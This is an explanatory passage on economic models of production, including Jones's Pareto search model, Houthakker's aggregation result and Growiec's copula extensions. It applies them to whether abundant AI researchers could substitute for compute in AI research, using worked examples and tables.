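The function is Cobb-Douglas because η is the same everywhere on the menu. When labor becomes abundant, the laboratory moves toward methods with lower output per unit of labor (a) and higher output per unit of compute (b), and a given percentage cut in a brings the same percentage gain in b anywhere on the menu. In the variant where method C needed 1.8 units of compute instead of 1, going from B to C still halved a but raised b by only 11% instead of 100%, so extra labor added little output.

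A producer could face this kind of trade-off for other reasons. Growiec (2013), *A Microfoundation for Normalized CES Production Functions with Factor–Augmenting Technical Change*, describes a 2011 model by León-Ledesma and Satchi in which techniques that rely heavily on one input cost more to adopt than techniques that use both in moderation. If the adoption cost does not depend on the units used to measure labor, this model also leads to a Cobb-Douglas function. Growiec shows that the model is mathematically equivalent to the menu.

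### Searching at random

The menu doesn't explain why η should be constant. In his main model, Jones derives the menu from a search. Researchers make N research efforts, which turn up N techniques on average. Each technique's b comes from a Pareto distribution with exponent β, and its a from a Pareto distribution with exponent α. The two draws are independent, so a technique that uses compute very efficiently is no more or less likely than others to use labor efficiently. The producer uses whichever technique yields the most output from its K and L.

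Take a single technique first. It yields more than some level y only if b is above y/K and a is above y/L. Because the draws are independent, the two chances multiply:

P(one technique yields more than y) = γ · K^β · L^α · y^(−(α+β)).

The constant γ depends only on the lowest values that a and b can take. Suppose, as an invented example, that both lowest values are 0.1, β is 1, α is 2, and the laboratory has 100 units each of compute and labor. A method yields more than 100 only if both a and b are above 1. One method in 10 has a b that high and one in 100 has an a that high, so one in 1,000 has both. One in 8,000 yields more than 200.

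The next step is to find the best of many techniques. If the laboratory's search turns up 1,000 methods on average, then on average one of them yields more than 100. Jones assumes that the number of techniques follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of how many independent events happen in a given stretch of time. Under this distribution, if x events happen on average, the chance that none happens is e^(−x). The chance that no method yields more than 100 is therefore e^(−1), or 37%. For any level y,

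P(the best technique yields at most y) = exp(−γ · N · K^β · L^α · y^(−(α+β))).

Statisticians call this a Fréchet distribution. The largest of many draws from a heavy-tailed distribution approximately follows it, whatever the finer details of that distribution, just as the sum of many ordinary draws approximately follows a bell curve.

The last step is to collect N, K and L in one place. Define z = (γ·N·K^β·L^α)^(1/(α+β)). The probability above then equals exp(−(z/y)^(α+β)), which depends only on the ratio of y to z. The output of the best technique is therefore z times a random number whose distribution is the same for every K, L and N. Taking the average gives

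expected Y = c · (N · K^β · L^α)^(1/(α+β)),

where c is a constant. The exponent on compute is θ = β/(α+β), the exponent on labor is α/(α+β), and they add up to 1.

In the example, z is 100 and expected output is 135. Eight times the labor quadruples expected output to 542, because the exponent on labor is 2/3. Eight times the compute only doubles it to 271, and so does finding eight times as many methods.

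The extra labor raises output because the laboratory changes methods. With 800 units of labor, a method yields more than 400 if its b is above 4 and its a is above 0.5. One method in 40 meets the first condition and one in 25 meets the second, so one in 1,000 meets both, the same fraction that yielded more than 100 before. The threshold pairs (a = 1, b = 1) and (a = 0.5, b = 4) both lie on the curve b = 1/a², which is a menu with η = α/β = 2. Jones therefore interprets the menu as a curve along which techniques are equally hard to find, and Growiec's *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change* defines the technology frontier by that property.

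Jones uses the Poisson assumption for convenience. In an appendix, Jones instead assumes that the search finds exactly N techniques, and gets the same formula in the limit as N grows. The Poisson assumption is already a good approximation for moderate N. With exactly 1,000 methods in the example, the chance that none yields more than 100 is 36.77%, compared with 36.79% under the Poisson assumption. With only 10 methods, and a threshold that each has a one in 10 chance of exceeding, the chance that none exceeds it is 34.9%, compared with the same 36.79%.

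The Cobb-Douglas result holds for average output only if α and β add up to more than 1. Otherwise, the tail of the Fréchet distribution is so heavy that expected output is infinite. Median output is finite and proportional to z even then, so the result still holds for the median producer.

### Which input is scarce

In the formula θ = β/(α+β), a lower β gives compute a smaller exponent, even though it also means a heavier tail, which makes methods that get a lot out of each unit of compute relatively easy to find. Jones's explanation is that capital and labor are hard to substitute within a technique, so better ideas for using an input reduce its share of output.

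With a Leontief technique, one input is nearly always scarce and some of the other is left over. If compute is scarce, 1% more compute raises output by 1%, and 1% more labor does nothing. If labor is scarce, the reverse is true. The average percentage increase in output from 1% more compute therefore equals the probability that compute is the scarce input in the technique the laboratory is using.

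We can find the chance that compute is the scarce input by raising the required output slightly, from 100 to 101. Of the methods that yield more than 100, about β% fall short of 101 because their b is too low, and about α% because their a is too low. So among the methods that yield between 100 and 101, the ratio of those short of compute to those short of labor is β to α. This ratio is the same at any level of output, so it also applies to the best method, however good that is. Compute is therefore the scarce input with probability β/(α+β), which is 1/3 in the example.

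A sceptic who says that a lack of compute is holding back a laboratory's research may thus be right about its current best method, and Jones's model implies that this will be the case a fraction θ of the time. If compute-saving methods are easier to find than in the example, with β = 0.5, θ falls to 1/5, and eight times the labor multiplies expected output by 5.3. If they are much harder to find, with β = 4, θ rises to 2/3, and eight times the labor only doubles expected output.

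Growiec works through the menu version with any number of inputs and finds that each input's exponent is its own Pareto exponent divided by the sum of all the inputs' Pareto exponents. If a laboratory also needed scarce human data, for example, a third Pareto exponent would be added to the sum, lowering the exponents on both compute and labor.

### Techniques that bend a little

Few real techniques are perfectly rigid. A researcher can nearly always gain something from an extra hour or a few more runs. Jones claims that this flexibility hardly affects the global production function, because the distribution of ideas determines its shape.

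Jones's result, like Houthakker's, relies on the fact that a power law keeps its form when rescaled. Multiplying labor by 8 makes every a·L eight times as large, so the number of techniques above any given level of output changes by a constant factor. That factor is 8^α whether the techniques are Leontief or CES with σ = 0.5. Allowing substitution within each technique changes the constant c but not the exponents, provided that each technique's σ stays below 1. The argument requires a and b to be independent, and Growiec shows that the shape of the individual techniques matters in general when they aren't.

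Jones checked the claim by simulation. He replaced the Leontief techniques with CES techniques that had ρ = −1, which means σ = 0.5, and he let the producer use two techniques at once, as the four-method laboratory did when it mixed B and C. He set α to 5 and β to 2.5, so the predicted θ was 1/3. In each round the computer drew about 500 techniques and worked out the global production function. It then picked a random amount of capital per worker, between the lowest and highest that any technique was designed for, and recorded the output per worker. After 1,000 rounds Jones fitted a straight line to the logarithms of output and capital. Its slope was 0.325, with a standard error of 0.006, which is less than one and a half standard errors below 1/3.

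The line fits the average well, but individual points scatter around it. Capital per worker accounted for 73% of the variation in output (R² = 0.73), and most of the rest comes from chance in which techniques were drawn. For Leontief techniques, the Fréchet distribution implies that the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of about 1.28/(α+β), which is 0.17 here. Two laboratories with the same compute and staff, each searching independently, would typically differ in output by something like 20%.

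That spread would have been much larger if Jones had used the exponents that studies of patent values and scientific productivity tend to find, which he puts between 0.5 and 1.5. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, θ is still 1/3, but the standard deviation rises to 0.86, so one standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides output by about 2.4. Jones chose higher exponents because low ones imply very large jumps. The median technique that beats the current record beats it by a factor of 2^(1/α), an improvement of about 40% if α is 2 and 15% if α is 5. He thought 40% was plausible for a single technique but too large for an economy. He found even 15% somewhat large, though he suspected that adding up many producers would smooth out the jumps.

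### A simulated century

In a second simulation, Jones followed one economy for 100 years. It saves a fifth of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year, and its cumulative research effort grows 10% a year. By the end it has discovered more than a million techniques, but it has used at most 200 of them because it never runs more than two at once.

Output per worker should grow at the growth rate of research effort divided by α, which comes to 2% a year. In the simulation it grew at 1.48% a year, excluding the first 20 years to reduce the influence of the starting point. Over 80 years, output per worker would multiply by about 3.3 at that rate, compared with about 5 at 2%. Jones reports a single run, so the gap could be due to chance in the draws or something more systematic.

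The share of output going to capital varied even more. It would always be one third if the economy were exactly Cobb-Douglas at every moment. The share falls while the economy keeps adding capital to a single technique, because with σ = 0.5 the added capital yields less and less. When the economy is moving from one technique to another and runs both, extra capital shifts production toward the new one at a constant rate of return, and the share rises. A switch to a newly discovered technique makes output jump. Jones traces these movements to how few techniques are any good at a given moment. The best of a million random draws are extreme values, which lie far apart, so the producer has a handful of widely spaced options, whereas the menu formula has a continuous curve.

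In the techniques that the economy used, output per worker rose over the century while output per unit of capital showed no trend. This illustrates Jones's other main result, that technical change is purely labor-augmenting in the long run. It happens because capital per worker keeps growing. By the same formula, a laboratory whose cognitive labor grew faster than its compute would choose methods with ever higher output per unit of compute.

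### Houthakker and Jones compared

Both results assume rigid techniques and Pareto tails, and in both the exponents on compute and labor are in the ratio β to α. They differ in how the producer uses the techniques.

| | Houthakker | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Where output comes from | Sum over many firms running at once | The best technique |
| Can the best technique do all the work? | No, each firm has a capacity limit | Yes, at any scale |
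| Returns to scale | Decreasing | Constant |
| Exponent on compute | β/(α+β+1) | β/(α+β) |
| Exponent on labor | α/(α+β+1) | α/(α+β) |
| Does the shape of a single technique matter? | Yes, the proof relies on Leontief firms | No, if a and b are independent |
| Output after eightfold labor (α = 2, β = 1) | × 2.8 | × 4 |

The extra 1 in Houthakker's denominators accounts for the share that goes to the owners of better-than-marginal firms. Jones's model has no such firms. If its producer doubles both compute and labor, the same technique is still best, and output doubles. He thinks a model of ideas should work this way, because a producer that duplicates its whole operation should get twice the output.

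The difference in the last row is large for a laboratory that expects to add many AI researchers, and it grows with the number added. With the same exponents and 1,000 times the labor, Houthakker's function gives 32 times the output and Jones's gives 100 times. The two functions are close only if α + β is large.

One mixed case is a 2004 model by Lagos, which Jones mentions. In it, firms match with workers, and the quality of each match is a draw from a Pareto distribution. Like Jones's model, it has constant returns to scale, but each unit of capital gets its own draw, so a firm cannot grow by repeating its best match. A laboratory in which every new project needed its own lucky idea would be closer to Lagos's model than to Jones's.

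Jones's theorem also differs from Houthakker's in that it is about a single producer, which may be a firm, an industry or a country, while Houthakker's is about an industry. A laboratory can therefore become flexible without other laboratories, or a market that moves inputs between them, as long as it knows many techniques and is willing to abandon the one it is using.

### The path of a single laboratory

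Expected output in Jones's formula is the average over all the collections of techniques that a search might have found. A laboratory has only one collection, so its own production function is a staircase or a chain of short curves. The Cobb-Douglas function is the average of all the production functions the laboratory might have had.

Jones's assumptions determine how long output stays flat as labor grows. Suppose that the laboratory uses one Leontief method at a time and that compute is the scarce input in its current best method. More labor then raises output only when another method, which previously needed too much labor, overtakes the current one. If the laboratory multiplies its labor by m, the probability that no method overtakes the current one is m^(−α). With α = 2, output stays exactly the same 83% of the time after a 10% increase in labor, 25% of the time after a doubling, and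 less than 2% of the time after an eightfold increase.

The average response across all laboratories is quite different from this one's. With α = 2 and β = 1, doubling labor raises expected output by 59%. A manager who hired 10% more researchers, saw no change and concluded that compute was the bottleneck would be right about another 10% increase but probably wrong about an eightfold one. The same holds for anyone who measures how one laboratory responds to small changes over a short period. A producer may also need time to find or adopt the method that suits its new mix of inputs, which is why Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, separated a low short-run elasticity from a long-run elasticity of 1.

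Mixing methods makes the steps less flat. A laboratory with idle labor can move part of its compute to any method that gets more output from each unit of compute, even if it has too little labor to use that method for all its compute. Extra labor then raises output immediately and keeps raising it until all the compute is in the known method with the highest b, which is where the four-method laboratory reached its ceiling.

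## How far does the flexibility reach, and how long does it take to appear?

A laboratory that has put all its compute into the known method with the highest b gains nothing from another researcher. In Jones's formula, however, expected output keeps growing as the same power of labor even if labor rises a millionfold. The formula misses the limit because one step in its derivation stops being true when labor is abundant enough.

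### Where the Cobb-Douglas range ends

The limits derived here are not in Jones's papers, but they follow from his assumptions by a short calculation.

Every method in his model yields at least γb per unit of compute and at least γa per unit of labor. The Pareto formula for the chance that b exceeds some value applies only above γb, and below γb the chance is 1. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2004), the working paper behind the 2005 article, therefore notes that a method's output is never less than the larger of γb·K and γa·L if we ignore cases where the other input runs out, but those cases are the ones that matter here.

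With unlimited compute, even the least labor-efficient method could produce γa·L. If labor rises while compute stays fixed, γa·L eventually exceeds the most that any method can produce with the laboratory's compute. Every method then has more labor than it can use, so its output depends only on its b and no longer on L.

To find the turning point, start from the typical output of the best method, which is about

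z = (N · γa^α · γb^β · K^β · L^α)^(1/(α+β)).

This is the z of the earlier derivation with its constant written out. The Cobb-Douglas formula holds as long as z is at least γa·L. Raising both sides to the power α + β and canceling what they share leaves

N · (γb·K)^β ≥ (γa·L)^β.

When compute is the abundant input, the condition is that z is at least γb·K, which leaves N · (γa·L)^α ≥ (γb·K)^α. Solving both for L/K gives the range:

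(γb/γa) · N^(−1/α) ≤ L/K ≤ (γb/γa) · N^(1/β).

Above the upper limit, output levels off near γb·K·N^(1/β) however much labor is added, because the highest b among N draws is typically about γb·N^(1/β). Below the lower limit, output stays near γa·L·N^(1/α) however much compute is added.

In the earlier example, with 1,000 methods, 100 units of compute, α = 2, β = 1 and a minimum of 0.1 for both productivities, the range runs from about 3 to 100,000 units of labor. Raising labor from 100 to 100,000 increases typical output from about 100 to about 10,000, as the formula predicts. Another thousandfold increase in labor would add almost nothing.

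If the median laboratory uses one Leontief method at a time, its output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula exactly until L/K reaches (γb/γa) · (N/ln 2)^(1/β), and is flat beyond that. If β is 1 or less, a few laboratories find methods that need so little compute that they keep average output rising however high L/K goes, although each laboratory still has a ceiling.

Output still has a ceiling when each method allows a little substitution between its inputs. With CES methods that have σ = 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labor yields twice what the best method could produce with its inputs in balance. This doubles the ceiling, which output approaches gradually as labor grows.

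### How many methods it takes

The upper limit on output depends on β and N but not on α, the exponent for labor productivity. That exponent affects how much output rises on the way to the limit. How far labor can keep replacing compute depends on whether some known methods need very little compute.

The table gives the upper limit as a multiple of γb/γa, the ratio of labor to compute that would suit the worst possible method.

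| β | 500 methods | 10,000 methods | 1 million methods | Methods needed for a multiple of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 63 | 464 | 10,000 | about 32,000 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 40 | 251 | about 32 million |
| 5 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 16 | 10^15 |

Nobody knows what γb/γa is for AI research, or where laboratories stand relative to it now. With 500 methods and β = 2.5, a laboratory that starts at that ratio can multiply its labor by 12 before it reaches the limit, which raises its output about 5.2 times if α is 5. A laboratory already at four times the ratio has the same limit, so it can only triple its labor.

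A result in Jones's 2003 paper leads to nearly the same limit by a different route. It gives the share of methods designed for no more than a given amount of capital per worker. With 500 methods, α = 5 and β = 2.5, about 333 of them suit a laboratory whose ratio of labor to compute is γb/γa. About 6 suit a laboratory at five times that ratio and fewer than one at twelve times, so a laboratory near the limit has run out of methods that suit its mix of inputs.

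Jones checked the Cobb-Douglas result with a simulation that used these same values, with γa = 1 and γb = 0.2. The formula should then hold when capital per worker is between about 0.4 and 17. Jones drew capital per worker evenly between the lowest and highest values that any technique in the round was designed for, typically about 0.5 to 14. So the fitted slope of 0.325 confirms the formula only inside the range where it should hold. The slope is also weak evidence about abundant labor, because only about one draw in 25 had less than 1 unit of capital per worker.

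Real data have the same weakness. Forethought points out that economists often estimate substitution in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while a forecast about automated AI research has to extend the estimate over several orders of magnitude. In Jones's simulation, the whole Cobb-Douglas range covers a 42-fold change in the ratio. As in the four-method laboratory, a good fit to data with twofold variation would not show where the range ends.

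A fixed stock of methods is therefore eventually rigid, and the limit moves out only as N grows. Jones's simulated economy avoids this problem because its research effort grows by 10% a year. Capital per worker rises in that economy, so the relevant limit is the one for abundant capital. That limit moves out by 10% divided by α, or 2% a year, which is also the long-run growth rate of capital per worker.

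For a laboratory with plenty of labor, N has to grow β times as fast as the ratio of labor to compute. Each doubling of the ratio requires twice as many methods if β is 1, and 5.7 times as many if β is 2.5. If every possible method needed at least some minimum amount of compute, discovering more methods could not move the limit past that minimum.

### Short run and long run

None of this shows how quickly a laboratory would move from one method to another. Jones had started with the question of timing. In his 2003 paper, he tries to explain why the share of income going to owners of capital changes as much as it does, when it would be constant in a competitive economy with a Cobb-Douglas production function.

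The data Jones collected show that capital's share of income isn't constant. Denmark's rose from about 0.3 to about 0.4 over the last quarter of the twentieth century. Of 35 American industries, 22 had significant trends of at least a tenth of a percentage point a year. In agriculture the share rose from 24.5% in 1960 to 41.5% in 1996, while in motor vehicles it fell from 40.9% to 21.7%. These changes largely canceled out, so the share for all the industries together rose only from 30.9% to 33.6%.

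Jones saw a conflict between these trends and a theorem about growth. Under the theorem, an economy can grow at a steady rate with a constant, positive capital share only if technical change raises the productivity of labor alone, or if the production function is Cobb-Douglas. The falling price of computers and other equipment suggested to him that technology was also improving capital, so the production function would have to be Cobb-Douglas. But Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of substitution of 1, and most studies found an elasticity below 1, though Jones found no single study especially compelling.

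His way out was a production function whose elasticity is below 1 in the short run and equal to 1 in the long run. Writing y for output per worker and k for capital per worker, it is

y = y* · [θ·(k/k*)^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0.

Here k* is the capital per worker that suits the technique in use, and y* is the output per worker at k*. In the short run k* is fixed, so the producer is on a CES curve. In the long run the producer adopts a technique that suits its new mix of inputs. Then k equals k*, the bracket equals 1, and output per worker equals y*, which is a Cobb-Douglas function of k*.

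Suppose a laboratory has θ = 1/3 and a short-run elasticity of 0.5, and its labor rises while its compute stays the same.

| Labor | Output before the method changes | Output after the method changes |
|---|---|---|
| × 8 | × 2.4 | × 4 |
| × 64 | × 2.9 | × 16 |
| × 1,000 | × 3.0 | × 100 |

Before the method changes, output can never rise more than threefold. If each input earned what its last unit added, compute's share of output would rise from 33% to 80% after the eightfold rise in labor, then return to 33% once the laboratory had changed its method. Jones explains trends in capital shares by the same mechanism, with capital rather than labor as the growing input.

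Jones does not say how long the long run is. He says the gap between the two elasticities could have many causes, and that he would be equally happy with an explanation based on wage bargaining or on putty-clay machines. His search model explains why the long-run elasticity should be exactly 1, but it does not determine how fast the change happens. He also concedes that the model is an incomplete account of capital shares, because in his simulation the share falls gradually and rises in jumps.

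In the 2005 article, a producer can switch immediately to any technique it already knows, so the distinction between local and global production functions does not depend on time. Jones contrasts this with putty-clay models, in which the elasticity depends on how much time has passed.

In the "long run" of 2003, therefore, a producer may either switch to a technique it already knows or have to discover a new one. Inside the calculated range, a laboratory can typically switch to a known method, but beyond it there usually isn't one, and output stays flat until someone finds one.

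### What a short-run estimate measures

Switching takes time even when the new technique is well known. *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2019) models firms that choose from a menu like Jones's but pay for each change. At the cost level used in the paper, a 1% change in the ratio of labor productivity to capital productivity costs 0.1% of output. A 10% change within one quarter costs 9.5%, so firms spread a large change over many quarters. After a permanent improvement in technology, labor's share of income first falls and then overshoots its old level about 15 quarters later.

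León-Ledesma and Satchi set the short-run elasticity between 0.1 and 0.3, although estimates for the United States run from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as averages over a period in which the elasticity is rising to 1. To test this, they simulated data with a short-run elasticity of 0.2 and a long-run elasticity of 1. A standard regression on the simulated data gave an estimate of 0.6.

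An economist who measures an elasticity of 0.6 could therefore be looking at either a flexible economy partway through its adjustment or an economy whose elasticity is always 0.6. With a weight of one third on capital, output in the second economy could never rise above 5.2 times its starting level, however much labor was added, while output in the first could rise without limit. An estimate made soon after a laboratory adds many AI researchers would have the same ambiguity.

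### Weeks or years for AI research

Forethought's reply to the sceptic, based on the 2003 argument, is that AI researchers would reorganize research around abundant labor. It adds that fast-thinking AI systems could do this in days or weeks, whereas an economy takes years or decades. Anyone measuring ρ over a few months might then find a value close to 0, the Cobb-Douglas case.

This is plausible for switching. A manufacturer that wants to change its mix of labor and capital often has to build a new plant, whereas a lab can change much of its research process by rewriting software and reallocating chips. The costs that León-Ledesma and Satchi estimated from American quarterly data are a poor guide to that kind of change.

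It is less clear whether this flexibility extends to discovering new research methods, because finding out whether a method works may take compute. For example, replacing large training runs with small ones saves compute only if the small runs predict the results of the large ones, and the obvious way to check is to do some large runs. A laboratory can avoid some of these large runs by testing the method on records of past runs, but that is harder when the method is meant for a kind of model that nobody has trained yet.

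The rate at which a laboratory finds new methods can depend heavily on whether searching for them requires experiments. Jones mentions the logical possibility that the number of new research efforts in a period is proportional to the number of researchers. Suppose a laboratory has found 500 methods at 100 a year, and its ratio of labor to compute equals γb/γa. Its labor then grows a thousandfold while its compute stays the same. It now finds 100,000 methods a year if searching takes only thought, but still 100 a year if every candidate method needs an experiment and compute already limits the number of experiments. The table shows how long the laboratory would take in each case to find enough methods for the Cobb-Douglas formula to hold at the new ratio.

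| β | Methods needed | Search takes only thought | Compute limits the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 days | 5 years |
| 1.5 | about 32,000 | 16 weeks | about 310 years |
| 2.5 | about 32 million | about 320 years | about 320,000 years |

These numbers are invented, and a laboratory would benefit from new methods long before it had found them all. At β = 2.5, for example, the laboratory looks unable to find the full range of methods, but the ceiling on output still rises in the first year, by more than eightfold if the search takes only thought and by 8% if compute limits the search. So Forethought's "days or weeks" could be right about discovery as well as switching, but only if methods that save compute are fairly common and the laboratory can find them without using much compute.

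Forethought also gives an extreme example in which labor needs no new method of this kind. With unlimited AI researchers, a laboratory could simulate an experiment by having them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Forethought calls this a toy example that would not be feasible in practice. AI researchers also run on chips, so this would shift the demand for compute from experiments to running the researchers.

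The evidence does not yet settle how fast a laboratory could adjust. Cunningham and colleagues write that the form of the function combining human researchers, AI capabilities and experimental compute is not obvious. Two of these researchers write in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the evidence for a bottleneck from experiments is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how much compute they spend on experiments in each research area over time. Such records could show whether a laboratory that gains many AI researchers switches within weeks to smaller experiments that use less compute, or keeps running the same kind.

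## What if good ideas are not Pareto-distributed?

Every random search so far drew its methods from independent Pareto distributions, but the search works the same way with any distribution. If a laboratory's search turns up N methods on average, its typical output is the level y that one of those methods exceeds on average:

N · P(b > y/K and a > y/L) = 1.

With independent Pareto draws, solving for y gives the z of the earlier derivation, which is a Cobb-Douglas function. Other distributions give other functions.

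### One search, three distributions

Suppose that a and b follow exponential distributions with a mean of 1, so that the chance of b exceeding x is e^(−x). The chance that a method yields more than y is then e^(−y/K − y/L), and the equation gives

y = ln N / (1/K + 1/L).

This is a CES function with σ = 0.5. The methods are as rigid as Jones's, and the laboratory is just as free to switch between them, but a laboratory that starts with equal amounts of compute and labor can never more than double its output by adding labor. The unit elasticity therefore comes from the Pareto distribution, not from aggregation itself. A longer search doesn't change this, because increasing N only scales the whole function in proportion to ln N.

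The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, lies between the two. The table compares three laboratories that each know 1,000 methods and start with equal inputs. The second column shows how much more productive the best methods are than the ordinary ones, and the others show how much output rises when labor increases and compute stays fixed.

| Distribution of a and b | Top 1 in 1,000, relative to the median | Labor × 8 | Labor × 64 | Labor × 1,000 |
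|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 500 | × 2.8 | × 8 | × 32 |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of the logarithm 2 | about 480 | × 2.5 | × 5.2 | × 9.4 |
| Exponential | 10 | × 1.8 | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |

The Pareto and lognormal laboratories look alike at the median and among the top 1 in 1,000 methods, and they respond similarly to eight times the labor. The lognormal laboratory has an elasticity of about 0.84 at the start, which an economist could easily mistake for 1. But with a thousand times the labor, the lognormal laboratory gains less than a third as much as the Pareto laboratory.

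Growiec generalized the exponential case in 2013, proving that the aggregate function is CES if a and b follow independent Weibull distributions. The Weibull family includes the exponential, and its tail gets thinner as its parameter c rises. For Leontief methods, the search equation gives σ = 1/(1 + c), so σ is 0.67 when c is 0.5 and 0.33 when c is 2. Weibull distributions arise naturally when a technique has many parts and works only as well as its weakest one. Growiec (2013), in *Online Appendix to "A Microfoundation for Normalized CES Production Functions"*, also derives the Cobb-Douglas case but calls its assumption of independent Pareto draws empirically problematic.

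### Methods that save both compute and labor

Pareto tails alone are not enough for a Cobb-Douglas function, because Jones also needs a and b to be independent. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, objects that Jones assumes this arbitrarily and gives no reason for it. In the published version, Growiec, in *A new class of production functions*, keeps the Pareto distributions and links them with a copula, a formula that turns two separate distributions into a joint one. Let u be the chance that a method's a exceeds some value, and v the chance that its b exceeds some other value. The Clayton copula sets the chance that both happen at

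(u^(−δ) + v^(−δ) − 1)^(−1/δ).

The parameter δ measures the dependence between a method's labor productivity and its compute productivity. At δ = 0 the formula becomes u · v, so the two are independent. Methods that use labor well tend to use compute well if δ is positive and badly if it is negative. Suppose one method in 10 passes a test for labor productivity and one in 10 passes a test for compute productivity. Then one method in 100 passes both if δ = 0, about one in 28 if δ = 0.5, and about one in 4,100 if δ = −0.25.

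If both Pareto exponents equal α and the methods are Leontief, Growiec's global production function is CES with

σ = 1/(1 + αδ).

The elasticity is thus below 1 when dependence is positive and above 1 when it is negative. With α = 2, σ is 0.5 when δ is 0.5 and 2 when δ is −0.25. Thinner tails make the elasticity more sensitive to dependence. With α = 5, the value Jones used for labor in his simulation, δ = 0.2 is enough to lower σ to 0.5, and at that δ one method in 48 passes both tests.

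The search equation shows how dependence affects a particular laboratory. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 methods and 100 units of compute, both exponents are 2, and both productivities have a minimum of 0.1.

| Labor | δ = −0.25 (σ = 2) | δ = 0 (σ = 1) | δ = 0.5 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 56 | 163 |
| 800 | 106 | 159 | 290 |
| 3,200 or more | 316 | 316 | 316 |

The ceiling is the same in all three columns because it depends only on the highest b among the 1,000 methods, and the copula does not change the distribution of b. Dependence changes how close the laboratory is to the ceiling before it adds any labor. With positive dependence, some methods are good in both respects, so a laboratory with 100 units of each input already produces more than half of its ceiling. It gains the least from extra labor, but its output is the highest at every level of labor below the ceiling.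 In this model, a low σ therefore means that extra labor can add little to current output, which matters for forecasts that multiply today's output.

Growiec points out that negative dependence puts an upper limit on progress, because eventually any method with a higher a must have a lower b. In the example with δ = −0.25, the typical output of a laboratory with 100 units of each input never exceeds 40, even if it finds a billion methods.

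The shape of the individual technique also matters again. Let ρ be the CES parameter of each technique. Growiec's formula for the parameter of the laboratory as a whole then amounts to

1/ρ(laboratory) = 1/ρ − 1/(αδ).

If αδ is 1, the laboratory's σ is 0.5 with Leontief techniques and 0.67 with techniques that have a σ of 0.5. With independent draws, the laboratory's σ would be the same in both cases. As δ becomes very large, the laboratory's σ falls to that of a single technique. Techniques then differ only in overall quality and all suit nearly the same ratio of labor to compute, so switching between them no longer helps the laboratory substitute between labor and compute.

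When α and β differ, Growiec has no explicit formula, and the elasticity can vary along the curve. He calls the whole class of functions Clayton-Pareto, which includes both Cobb-Douglas and CES functions. He says that no empirical evidence exists on how the two productivities depend on each other. In a laboratory, the dependence could be positive or negative. A tool that catches bugs before a run starts contributes to positive dependence because it saves both researchers' time and compute, while a broad automated sweep contributes to negative dependence because it uses more compute to save researchers' time.

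### Capacity limits and the CES function

Houthakker's result is just as sensitive to the distribution. ten Raa describes two follow-ups in the simpler model, where capital stays inside each firm and only labor moves. David Levhari found the distribution of capital across firms that makes total output a CES function of total capital and labor. Joan Muysken later showed that beta distributions, which cover a bounded range, can produce Cobb-Douglas functions, CES functions and functions whose elasticity varies.

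For example, suppose an industry's firms have a total capacity of 200 units, and the capacity with labor productivity above x is 200 · (1 − √(x/2)), where x runs from 0 to 2. Productivity then follows a beta distribution scaled to that range. With 100 units of labor, the industry runs every firm whose productivity is above 0.5 and produces 100. With 400 units, it runs every firm above 0.08 and produces 160. These outputs match the σ = 0.5 column of the first table comparing Leontief, CES and Cobb-Douglas functions.

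Output can never exceed 200, because at that point every firm is running. In the Pareto version, the capacity above x is proportional to x^(−α), so there is always more capacity among firms that use labor less efficiently, which is the only reason substitution can continue without limit. The result is consistent with the finding by Agaltsov and colleagues that no distribution of capacity gives a CES function with constant returns, because in their model both inputs move between firms.

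### Does steady growth require Pareto tails?

Jones's theoretical reason for expecting Pareto tails comes from Samuel Kortum's 1997 growth model. In the model, researchers draw productivity levels from a distribution, and producers use the best one found so far. Jones explains that productivity grows at a steady exponential rate only if the distribution has a Pareto upper tail. With a thinner tail, such as a lognormal or exponential one, the growth rate falls toward zero.

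Suppose researchers make a thousand draws, then a million, then a billion. With a Pareto exponent of 5, each thousandfold increase multiplies the best draw by about 4. With an exponential distribution, the best draw is about 6.9 times the mean after a thousand draws, 13.8 times after a million and 20.7 times after a billion. The first thousandfold increase doubles the best draw and the second raises it by only half, but steady growth needs the same proportional gain each time.

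But steady growth is evidence about how much the best technique yields overall, while the elasticity σ depends on how a and b vary together. In Growiec's model with positive dependence, the chance that a technique yields more than y still falls as a power of y when y is large. An economy that drew its techniques from this distribution could grow steadily with a σ of 0.5. So Kortum's argument could be right without implying a Cobb-Douglas function.

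Jones later weakened the argument for Pareto tails in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), which treats new ideas as combinations of existing ones, as Gutenberg's press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. If a recipe can include or omit each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, or about a thousand with 10 ingredients and a trillion with 40. If each recipe's productivity is drawn from an exponential distribution, the best draw grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and so in proportion to N. Productivity then grows at a steady rate if the number of ingredients does, so steady growth doesn't require a Pareto tail. Normal and Weibull distributions also give steady growth, while lognormal draws make growth speed up.

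Jones tests the two models by counting ideas. With Pareto tails, each new record is a proportional improvement on the last, so a constant number of valuable ideas per year is enough for steady growth. With thin tails, the improvements are smaller, so steady growth requires more valuable ideas each year. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's Pareto model. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the American patent office granted 390,000 in total. Jones calculates that this rise would have made growth about eight times as fast if Kortum's model were right.

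Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, so Jones also looks at a count of breakthrough patents, which Kelly and colleagues identified from the patents' text as both novel and influential. That count rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980. Academic publications have increased by a factor of 5 to 9 since 1970. Jones concludes that the evidence favors thin tails, but he says nobody has solid measures of innovation. Counts like these can also rise because researchers divide their work into smaller pieces.

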